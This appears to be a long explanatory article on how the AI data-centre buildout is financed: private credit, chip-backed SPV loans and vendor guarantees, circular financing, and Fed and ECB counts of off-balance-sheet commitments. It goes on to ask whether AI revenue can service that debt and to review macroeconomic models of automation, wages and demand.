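Private-credit funds lend to borrowers who need faster or more flexible financing than banks or the bond market offer. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that these funds' loans to AI-related companies, including data-analysis and cloud companies as well as data-centre builders, have grown from less than 1% of all private credit to almost 8%, or more than $200 billion. They project that these loans will reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

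The average AI loan was $169 million, nearly twice the average for other borrowers, and 46% of the AI loans had collateral. The loans lasted 4.7 years on average, so a developer who finances a building this way has to refinance it several times. AI borrowers paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers.

Aldasoro and colleagues see a contradiction between the interest rates on AI loans, which imply about the same risk as other private loans, and share prices, which imply exceptional profits. In their view, either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the rewards. But a company with a wide range of possible futures could deserve both an ordinary interest rate and a high share price. A lender receives the same interest however well the borrower does and cares mainly about the chance of default, whereas a shareholder gains from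 a small chance of enormous profits.

Morgan Stanley projected that private credit would supply about $800 billion of the debt for hyperscalers' computing needs from 2025 to 2028, and corporate bonds only about $200 billion, according to figures in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. By the middle of 2026, the hyperscalers had already sold more than $240 billion of bonds. The strongest companies therefore owe more of the new debt directly than Morgan Stanley expected.

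### Loans against chips

Companies that borrow against their chips include neoclouds such as CoreWeave. The law firm Quinn Emanuel uses CoreWeave's $7.5 billion loan as an example. Because the resale value of chips is so uncertain, lenders usually protect themselves with short loans and customer contracts that cover the payments. In *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), the law firm BCLP sees a role for take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it.

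The largest deal so far pays for chips that Anthropic will use. An SPV has arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, mainly through the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone, to buy more than a gigawatt of Google-designed chips, known as TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Epoch AI describes three classes of lender:

| Class | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Guarantee from Broadcom |
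|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom makes the chips, so it earns money from the sale it is helping to finance. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the SPV owed the full $34.5 billion, and the chips sold for $12 billion. The A lenders would take all $12 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $18 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose everything. Broadcom's promise is reportedly capped at $29 billion, so the A lenders would lose money only if the chips sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom could not pay.

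The weak point of the guarantee is Broadcom's ability to pay, which Hepp compares to that of the insurers who guaranteed mortgage bonds before 2008. Anthropic would most likely stop paying in a slump in demand for AI, and the same slump would hurt Broadcom's chip sales and flood the market with used chips. The comparison is imperfect because Broadcom has other businesses, the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, and Broadcom's exposure shrinks as Anthropic makes its payments. The lenders price the deal as if the guarantee were worth a lot. The B lenders' rate is 2.75 percentage points above the A2 rate, which compensates them both for having no guarantee and for being repaid last.

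### Chipmakers that finance their customers

Broadcom lends its credit. Other suppliers put in cash, and some of it comes straight back to them as sales. This is circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. A simple case works like this:

1. A chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI start-up.
2. The start-up spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make.
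3. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit. It has $3 billion less cash than it started with, and it owns shares that cost $10 billion.
4. If the start-up finds enough paying customers, the shares are worth $10 billion or more and the profit was real.
5. If it fails, the chipmaker writes the shares down to zero. The earlier profit disappears, and the chipmaker has lost the $3 billion it spent on making the chips.

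Nobody else has lost money so far. Suppose a lender, impressed by the chipmaker's investment, adds $20 billion, and the start-up buys $30 billion of chips that cost $9 billion to make. The chipmaker has spent $19 billion on its investment and on making the chips, and has taken in $30 billion, so it is $11 billion ahead in cash. If the start-up then fails and the chips sell for $6 billion, the lender loses $14 billion and the chipmaker is still $11 billion ahead. If the chipmaker had guaranteed the loan, it would have covered the lender's $14 billion loss and ended up $3 billion down, so a guarantee leaves more of the risk with the company that gains from the sale.

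In practice, the roles of supplier, investor and guarantor can overlap. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, owns stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which use its products. In September 2025 it also agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others until early 2032. Meta made a similar promise to a cloud provider, worth up to $14.72 billion over five years. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations at a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia must pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent or defaults, and the guarantee's ceiling falls over 20 years, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an advisory firm's reading of company filings.

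The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that these links make it hard for outsiders to know how much demand would exist without the suppliers' money. The links also affect profits unrelated to chip sales, since part of the "other income" that Alphabet and Amazon report comes from increases in the value of their Anthropic shares. The working paper *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) argues that long-term contracts can act as a kind of credit. A signed contract raises the value of the company that will be paid, which lets it borrow more to build more data centres. If investors come to doubt the contract, the process reverses.

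AI developers also receive money from outside the circle of suppliers that invest in them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, to over $47 billion. Most of Anthropic's customers are not its investors, and the growth is too fast for suppliers' money to explain most of it, though this doesn't show whether such revenue can cover the costs.

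### What the Fed and the ECB counted

In November 2026, the Federal Reserve and the ECB published totals for off-balance-sheet commitments. The Fed's total is more than $3 trillion and covers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom.

By the middle of the year, these seven companies had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not started and more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The Fed's Michael Barr expected their recorded debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026. He also said the commitments had grown faster than the debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

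The ECB's estimate for the same date was more than $4 trillion. It used a different method and included Anthropic, which has signed very large contracts for computing. The extra trillion is therefore not evidence of growth between the two counts, which appeared a day apart.

Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. This included $1.14 trillion in leases that had not started and $1.93 trillion in purchase and supply contracts. Guarantees for other companies made up $115 billion, or about 4%. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, signed too late to be counted, would raise that share to about 7%. Some of the contracts have little to do with data centres. Alphabet's $707 billion, for example, includes payments for content.

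Adding these totals to the companies' debt would be a mistake, as the Fed cautions. The Fed's figures are undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due next month. The 15-year lease that starts in 2028 counts as $15 billion, although $8.6 billion invested at 6% in 2026 would cover all the rent. A company that borrowed $9.7 billion at 6% and repaid it over 15 years would also pay $15 billion in total, but it would report a debt of $9.7 billion, because reported debt excludes future interest.

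Some of the promises may also never require payment. The total includes guarantees at their maximum amount, even if the tenant never defaults. It includes both Meta's rent at Hyperion and its guarantee of the campus's value, although Meta becomes less likely to owe much under the guarantee with each year of rent it pays. Purchase contracts bring the buyer something in return. If Microsoft orders chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders parts for them from its own suppliers, the total can include both orders, even though Nvidia will pay its suppliers out of Microsoft's payment.

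Hyperscalers' payment commitments matter to lenders because other companies have borrowed against them. The ECB calls these commitments "debt-like in economic terms" and expects that, if earnings disappoint, the debt behind the buildout would gradually appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. Similarly, in December 2007 Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had designed to sit off its books.

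### Reasons for calm

Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements in January 2026, judged the risks to financial stability moderate. The companies behind the boom had historically carried much less debt than other American firms. AI-related investment in data centres and chip factories came to about 1% of US output, similar to investment in the shale oil boom of the 2010s. The average private-credit fund had only about 5% of its loans in AI.

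That assessment rests largely on figures from 2025, before the hyperscalers doubled their spending. *Building AI on credit* (Eren 2026), a later BIS bulletin, reports that a rising share of the spending is financed with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. The hyperscalers had room to borrow because they started with low debt, and they have been using it.

The five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom can still borrow a good deal more. If the seven companies' unstarted leases resemble the 15-year example, each dollar of future rent is worth about 58 cents today, and their $1.14 trillion of leases is equivalent to about $650 billion of debt. Adding their $800 billion of recorded debt brings the total to about $1.45 trillion. The hyperscalers' operations brought in more than $400 billion in 2025, so the total is less than four years of cash flow, even without Nvidia's and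 Broadcom's earnings. Few lenders would consider that dangerous for businesses this profitable.

The calculation assumes that the companies could use their cash to pay creditors, but they now spend all of it on construction. They could cut back only as fast as their contracts allow. At the end of March 2026 Meta had $237.67 billion of commitments it could not cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and data centres, with $47.65 billion due in 2027. Much of the rest of its spending is probably still optional. That flexibility helps Meta's bondholders but is a risk for lenders to the developers and neoclouds, whose income depends on that spending.

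## Whether AI revenue can service the debt

The hyperscalers will keep building and renting data centres only while they expect customers to pay enough for the AI that runs in them. The revenue they need depends mainly on how long the chips last.

### What a trillion dollars of data centres must earn

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on AI data centres, $600 billion on chips that last five years and $400 billion on buildings and power equipment that last twenty. The chips lose $120 billion of value a year and the rest loses $20 billion. Financing at 7% a year adds $70 billion. The data centres must then earn about $210 billion a year to cover these costs, plus enough to pay for electricity and staff. If the chips last only three years, they lose $200 billion of value a year and the total rises to $290 billion.

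The $70 billion finance cost is for the first year, and it falls as the owner repays the money. With equal yearly instalments, as on a mortgage, the owner would pay about $184 billion a year if the chips last five years and $266 billion if they last three.

The real mix of spending is close to this. Alphabet said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) puts chips and other gear at around 80% of the cost of a single data centre. The table gives the yearly cost of $1 trillion for both mixes.

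| Share spent on chips | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $290 billion | $210 billion | $190 billion |
| 80% | $347 billion | $240 billion | $213 billion |

Electricity adds little to the total. At the Brookings estimate of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt campus, $1 trillion buys about 24 gigawatts. Running all of it day and night would use about 214 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $15 billion at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. That brings the total for five-year chips to about $225 billion.

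Lenders need less than this. If they put up half of the trillion on the same terms, the owners owe them about $92 billion a year in equal instalments. If the data centres earn between that and $184 billion a year after running costs, shareholders lose money but lenders are still repaid. Lenders have a much smaller margin of safety in a project like Hyperion, where debt may have paid for about 90% of the cost.

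Data centres collect rent from AI companies, which also have to pay researchers and sales staff. Tully reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion, or 48% of its revenue, on compute (the chip time it uses to train and run its models). At that ratio, customers would have to spend about $470 billion a year on AI for the data centres to collect $225 billion. If AI companies passed on 70% of their revenue, customers would have to spend about $320 billion.

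Some data centres don't need AI subscribers. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, note that Meta's data centres mainly serve its own applications, and Meta can earn the cost back through advertising. But $1 trillion is a modest total. Fitzgerald puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion, and expects about $1 trillion in 2027.

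### What customers pay now

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

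AI companies often quote annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a whole year. News outlets reported in September that OpenAI's had reached $70 billion, but *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts it at $50 billion. The two figures use different accounting methods. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was calculated using Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies.

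The lower figure is the right one for judging whether OpenAI can pay its own bills. The higher figure is better for judging whether AI revenue can pay for data centres, because the customer did spend $100 and the cloud company can put its share towards construction.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

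Customers of the two companies therefore pay roughly $140 billion a year. At Anthropic's spending ratio, $1 trillion of data centres would need $470 billion a year in revenue. If sales grew 40% a year, they would reach that level in about three and a half years, by which time a chip bought today would be near the end of its five-year life. At Anthropic's latest growth rate, 47% in a single quarter, they would reach it in less than a year. The $140 billion excludes AI sold by Google, Microsoft and many smaller firms.

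Cloud companies have much larger sales. Amazon's cloud business took in $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks it can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But hyperscalers do not report AI revenue separately from other cloud revenue, and Carpinelli and colleagues think conventional services probably still make up most of the total.

Adding cloud sales to the AI companies' sales would also count some money twice. Suppose customers pay an AI company $100, the AI company pays a cloud company $50 for compute, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $30. The three report $180 of sales in total, but only $100 came from outside the industry. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) lists Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion in a single quarter among the signs of real demand, but most of that revenue is a cost that data-centre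 owners still have to recover.

Sometimes part of a cloud company's revenue comes from investors in AI companies rather than from those companies' customers. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received about $16 billion from OpenAI, more than OpenAI received from all its customers, and investors covered the difference.

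Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate is one of the more reassuring: new data centres could pay for themselves quickly at current prices and rates of use. Owners do earn those prices, but part of the rent came from people buying shares in AI companies, who may stop, and this weakens the estimate. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence that AI can pay for itself, because its customers now cover nearly all its costs.

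By early November, Anthropic had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of sales at the third-quarter pace. Tully reports that seven of these deals total $630 billion and that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If they left, Anthropic's landlords would have to rely on its $147 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, and on any guarantees from other companies.

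### Cheaper models and price cuts

A more efficient model does the same work with less chip time. If it needs a tenth of the time, customers must ask for ten times as much work to keep the same chips busy. Fitzgerald reports that Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That should help Meta, since Muse is expensive to run. A neocloud that rents out chips by the hour benefits only if use grows as fast as efficiency.

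Demand for compute seems to have kept up with supply so far. Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term compute than for compute under its long-term contracts, and owners with many idle chips could not charge such a premium.

Competition can cut prices even when costs have not fallen. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026) credits OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to contract discounts and lower prices on new models, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its sales still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in use added about ten times as much revenue as the price cuts removed. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, but mostly because of expensive short-term compute. Price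 cuts would do more damage once most firms that want AI already use it heavily.

### Slow adoption and late power

Businesses have adopted AI quickly. Anthropic had 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000 a year at the end of September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier. The customers it already had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much (a net revenue retention of about 900%). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of its revenue.

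Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports that Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. Dina also cites an October Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected $70 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year. OpenAI had ended September at about $50 billion, so it would have to grow 40% in three months to reach that target. If both companies stopped growing now, their $140 billion of sales would support only about $300 billion of data centres, less than half of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

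Data centres can also open late. If a $10 billion data centre already has $6 billion of chips installed and its grid connection arrives a year late, the chips lose $1.2 billion of value without earning anything, and financing costs another $0.7 billion. If the owner had put off buying the chips, the delay would have cost only the $0.28 billion of financing on the building.

Wang and Chen cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were delivering capacity late. Such delays hurt lenders to the late sites but help lenders to sites already open, because scarcity keeps rents high. If many late sites open at about the same time, rents could fall for all of them.

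### Ageing chips in full data centres

A data centre can be fully rented and still not earn enough to repay its owner's lenders. Suppose a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, and the owner borrows all of it for five years at 7%. The yearly payment is about $9,750, so the chip must earn $1.11 an hour, day and night, to cover the loan alone. Including cooling and the rest of the server, it might use 1.5 kilowatts, or about 10 cents of electricity an hour. If better chips push the rent down to 60 cents in the third year, the owner will keep renting it out because the rent still exceeds the cost of electricity. But the 50 cents left after electricity covers less than half of the loan payment.

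Carpinelli and colleagues report high occupancy, but this is only partial evidence that the debt is safe. Take-or-pay contracts weaken this evidence further, because a customer may be paying for chips it does not use. Lenders can learn more from rents. Rents are also the best public guide to what an old chip is worth, because owners sell used chips mostly in private. Anthropic pays a premium for short-term compute, which suggests that, for now, anyone with a working chip can rent it out.

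That evidence comes from a shortage. Hepp estimates that faster chips displace existing AI chips as the best available every two or three years, but during a shortage the older chips can still rent for a high price. Their rent could drop quickly when supply catches up. An owner that writes its servers off over six years would then find that it had overstated its profits. The loss would reach lenders whose loans outlast the customer's contract.

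### How much of the revenue is wages

AI companies hope to earn much of their revenue from money that employers now pay to staff. American employers spend roughly $16 trillion a year on pay and benefits. How much of that a given amount of AI revenue would displace depends on two numbers. The first is the price ratio, which is what an employer pays for AI as a share of the pay it saves. The second is the share of AI revenue that comes from replacing staff, since some customers buy AI to do work that nobody was doing before.

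Displaced pay = AI revenue × share that replaces staff ÷ price ratio

Sales of $470 billion a year would support $1 trillion of data centres. If half of those sales are of AI that replaces staff, and that AI costs a quarter of the pay it saves, it displaces $940 billion of pay a year (470 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25), about 6% of total pay.

| Price ratio | All AI revenue replaces staff | Half of it does |
|---|---|---|
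| 10% | $4.7 trillion (29% of US pay) | $2.35 trillion (15%) |
| 25% | $1.9 trillion (12%) | $940 billion (6%) |
| 50% | $940 billion (6%) | $470 billion (3%) |

The same formula gives a rough check on whether AI is replacing staff now. If all of today's $140 billion of AI spending replaced staff at a price ratio of 10%, displaced pay would be $1.4 trillion, nearly 9% of the American total. Some customers are abroad, but losses near that scale would be obvious, and in September Barr saw no material effect on the labour market. So either most AI spending pays for extra work, as when a programmer uses an AI coding tool and keeps the job, or AI still costs a large fraction of the pay it saves.

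Cheap AI can hurt both groups of lenders, as in the example of the clerk replaced for $8,000 a year. If AI took over $3.2 trillion a year of American paid work, a fifth of the total, at 10% of the cost of the workers, employers would pay AI companies $320 billion a year. That would be too little to support $1 trillion of data centres at Anthropic's spending ratio.

The revenue needed grows with investment. Wang and Chen quote a Goldman Sachs model in which yearly AI investment rises from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. If it rose steadily, with the same mix of chips and buildings, depreciation and finance would cost nearly $1.2 trillion in 2031, and customers would have to spend about $2.5 trillion. If half of that spending replaced staff, and AI cost a quarter as much as the pay it replaced, the displaced pay would be $5 trillion, or 31% of today's American total. The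 customers would be spread across the world, where total pay is several times larger. Even so, AI would have to replace a great deal of paid work or create a great deal of new output to support investment on this scale.

### Whether high valuations can justify themselves

AI revenue that falls short today may still grow in time to service the debt if investors fund construction in the meantime. Ricardo Caballero, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that investors' optimism can help bring about the growth they expect. He developed the idea with Emmanuel Farhi and Mohamad Hammour in *Speculative Growth* (2006), a paper about the American boom of the 1990s, and applied it to AI in 2026.

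In this argument, high share prices let companies raise money cheaply and build more. The extra capital makes the economy grow, which increases the savings available for investment. Plentiful savings keep the cost of capital low, which makes future profits worth more today and supports the high share prices. Low share prices can also sustain themselves, because companies that cannot raise money cheaply do not build. AI might strengthen the upward loop if it shifts income towards business owners, who save a larger share of it than workers do, but that shift could also reduce consumer spending.

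Cheap capital helps most when assets last a long time, and AI chips have short lives. If finance cost 4% instead of 7%, the yearly cost of the trillion-dollar example would fall from $210 billion to $180 billion, a saving of 14%. For a trillion dollars of railways lasting fifty years, it would fall from $90 billion to $60 billion, a saving of a third. Investors also have to stay optimistic until the revenue comes. A railway built in a boom is still usable if its traffic takes ten years to arrive, but a chip bought in 2026 will probably be obsolete by then.

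PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least five times its third-quarter pace. In November the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. They think realised revenue supports the largest listed infrastructure companies, and they see more danger in privately held AI developers and speculative data-centre projects. However, the large companies now have less spare cash to draw on while they wait for revenue to grow. Fitzgerald puts the four hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, at $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

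Optimistic investment is also safer for the financial system when it is funded with shares rather than loans. OpenAI recently completed the first $11 billion of a funding round that values it at $1.25 trillion. The $11 billion is about equal to its adjusted operating loss for one quarter. As long as investors keep buying shares on such terms, their money covers the gap between what AI customers pay and what the computing costs. If they stopped, OpenAI would have to cut its computing bill or find other funding, and the developers who borrowed against its leases might be unable to repay their lenders.

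## What falling wages do to spending and profits

When AI replaces workers, the workers have less to spend and the people who receive the savings have more. The usual argument is that total spending still falls, because workers have a higher propensity to consume than owners, meaning they spend more of each extra dollar of income. In a stress test of the economy, Meng and Chen (2026) put this propensity at 85 cents per dollar for wages and cite estimates of 30 to 40 cents for income from capital. At 85 and 35 cents, consumption falls by $50 for every $100 that moves from wages to profits. Meng and Chen published the stress test in March and replaced it in November with a different, empirical paper, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

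The spending gap is wider if owners gain through higher share prices rather than cash. An illustrative calculation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gives about 1.6 cents of extra consumption for each dollar of such gains.

### Kalecki's profit identity

It may seem that firms must gain whatever workers lose, but workers' spending is also firms' sales. Michał Kalecki, the economist whose equation Minsky used, worked out what total profits must equal. Every dollar that somebody spends on newly produced goods and services is income for somebody else, so total spending equals total income. Spending consists of consumption by workers and owners, investment, government purchases, and net exports (exports minus imports). Income consists of wages and profits after tax, plus the tax itself. Subtracting wages and taxes from both sides leaves:

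Profits = investment + owners' consumption + government deficit + net exports − workers' saving

Workers' saving has a minus sign because firms paid out that money as wages and did not get it back as sales.

The identity is true by accounting in any economy, but it explains profits only if we add a claim about cause. Kalecki treated spending as the cause and profits as the result, because a firm can decide to invest more next year but cannot simply decide to earn more.

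Suppose an economy has no foreign trade or taxes, and workers spend everything they earn. Firms invest 20, owners consume 15, and the government borrows and spends 5. Profits are then 40 at any labour share. If workers receive 60% of income, profits are the other 40% and output is 100. If the labour share falls to 50%, profits of 40 are half of income, so output falls to 80.

Sales fall in rounds. Firms first cut their wage bill from 60 to 50 and expect to keep the extra 10. Workers then spend 10 less, so sales drop to 90. Firms now pay half of that, 45, in wages, and sales drop to 85, then to 82.5, and so on towards 80. Firms end up with a higher margin on lower sales, and the same total profits as before.

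Employment falls along with output. If the labour share fell because hourly pay fell, and each worker still produces as much as before, employment falls by 20%. If it fell because machines replaced people while pay rates stayed the same, employment falls by a third, since the wage bill has dropped from 60 to 40.

Total profits do fall if firms invest less, or if workers use part of their wages to repay debt and the lenders do not spend the money:

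| | 60% labour share | 50% labour share | 50%, firms invest 5 less | 50%, workers repay 5 of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Owners' consumption | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Investment | 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Government deficit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Output | 100 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Profits | 40 | 40 | 35 | 35 |

Lower output can reduce investment. If an economy can produce 100 but sells only 80, a fifth of its capacity is idle, and firms with idle machines have little reason to buy more. Suppose firms invest 20, half to replace worn-out equipment and half to add capacity. If they stop adding capacity, investment falls to 10, profits to 30 and output to 60, which leaves even more machines idle. Wage cuts therefore hurt workers first and firms later, when business borrowers who were sound at the start may struggle to pay their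 debts.

The AI buildout is part of investment, so it has been raising other companies' profits. By Hepp's figures, the hyperscalers are spending about $380 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. If they returned to the 2025 level and nothing else changed, total US profits would fall by that amount, minus the part of it that had gone to imported chips and equipment. If a revenue shortfall at AI companies led to such a cut, it could reduce the income of firms that have never bought or sold AI.

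### Models of automation and weak demand

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend all their wages and capitalists, who own the machines, save more as they get richer. Production consists of many tasks, and an advance in AI lets machines take over more of them. Capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines perform. Dollar wages adjust slowly, so weak spending can put people out of work.

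In Fornaro and Wolf's first case, the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) fixed. Total capital income then stays the same however far automation goes, just as profits did in the Kalecki example, so output must fall as capital's share rises. In their numerical example, capital's share rises from 40% to 43%, and the economy could produce 10% more. But actual output falls by about 7% (0.40 ÷ 0.43 = 0.93), and workers' income falls by nearly 12%. Firms invest no more than before because weaker expected sales offset the appeal of the new machines. Fornaro and Wolf call these settings highly speculative and do not predict a slump.

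The result reverses if the central bank sets interest rates to keep everyone employed. Output then booms, led at first by investment. Workers consume less in the early years but eventually consume more than before AI, because they receive a smaller share of a much larger total.

Two things could stop the central bank from achieving this. Early on, automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through higher prices, and the central bank has to accept either more inflation or fewer jobs. Later, once the investment boom subsides, the economy may fall into a liquidity trap, in which people spend too little to keep everyone in work even at the lowest interest rate the central bank can set.

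Whether the economy falls into a liquidity trap depends on where interest rates and inflation start. In the example, safe bonds pay a real return of only 0.5% before AI arrives, and the real rate cannot go below zero. With prices rising 3.8% a year, as they were in the United States in October 2026, a policy rate of zero would mean a real rate of about −3.8%. The Federal Reserve therefore has more room to cut than the central bank in the model, though cutting rates with inflation that high would bring on the first problem.

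If automation destroys demand, firms that can see this coming might be expected to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competition prevents it. In their model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, and each further job costs more to automate than the last. With the ratios they use as an illustration, the sums for a worker paid $80,000 look like this:

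1. The AI costs 30% as much as the worker, or $24,000, so the firm saves $56,000 before the cost of fitting the AI into its business.
2. The worker replaces 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and so has $56,000 less to spend.
3. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, so the firms together lose $28,000 of sales.
4. If there are ten firms, the one that made the cut loses only $2,800 of those sales. The other nine lose the rest.

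Each firm therefore automates any job that costs less than $53,200 to convert ($56,000 − $2,800). The ten firms would earn the most together if they stopped at $28,000. Because conversion costs rise steadily from one job to the next, they automate almost twice as many jobs as they would at that limit. No firm gains by holding back alone, because the other nine would keep automating. A monopolist would stop at $28,000 because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

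More capable AI widens the gap, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others and those gains cancel out. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their measure understates the benefit to customers, who can buy more when prices fall. They argue that adding other industries would make the problem worse, because laid-off workers would cut their spending everywhere. Their model also leaves out investment, so the $24,000 paid for the AI drops out of demand. In reality, some of it would pay the electricians and engineers who build data centres. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) develops the idea into a model where automation can be self-fulfilling, with firms automating because they expect others to.

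Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a test for their theory. Technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits, so mass layoffs alongside falling profits would be a sign of the trap. Instead, US corporate profits rose 22.8% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, the fastest growth since late 2021 (Batten 2026, *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*). The investment boom could be masking some damage, but these figures show no sign of the trap.

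The stress test by Meng and Chen adds a feedback loop, in which weaker spending reduces profit margins and firms respond by automating faster. They ran 2,000 simulations with different settings. In the median simulation, new kinds of work absorb the displaced workers. In about 14%, demand falls short by more than 30%. Meng and Chen compare that 14% to the chance of a major financial crisis in any decade, but it is only the share of their simulations that ended badly, which depends on the ranges they chose for the settings. They also assumed that owners spend just 15 cents of each extra dollar. At that rate, moving $100 from wages to profits cuts consumption by $70 instead of $50. The 15-cent figure comes from their spending equation, in which the shares that workers and owners spend must add up to one, and it makes the test more severe.

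AI can do a lot of well-paid office work, and the best-paid fifth of American households account for between 47% and 65% of consumption. If they spent 10% less, total consumption would fall by 4.7% to 6.5%, about as much as in the 2007–2009 recession. This point from the stress test does not depend on its simulations. However, a 10% loss of income would probably reduce these households' spending by less than 10%, because well-paid people usually have savings.

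Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study how an economy pays for automation. Part of the money that firms invest in machines and AI comes from workers' savings, so automation that cuts wages too fast can reduce the savings that fund it. "Breakaway" is the point at which the owners of capital and AI save enough from their own income to pay for all further automation.

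Suppose the owners receive 40 of an economy's income of 100 and save half, and continued automation needs investment of 24. The owners save 20, so workers' savings have to provide the other 4. If the owners' income grows to 50 and the investment needed stays at 24, they save 25 and no longer need workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can move closer to breakaway even while it reduces total output, if it shifts enough income to owners.

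Workers' saving therefore helps automation in this model, whereas it reduces profits in Kalecki's example. In Kalecki's example, workers and machines are idle because firms lack customers, while Edhan and Hellman's economy sells everything it can produce but lacks savings. Both effects could matter for AI debt, since pension funds and insurers, which invest workers' savings, are among the main buyers of hyperscaler bonds.

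### What could make up for lost wages

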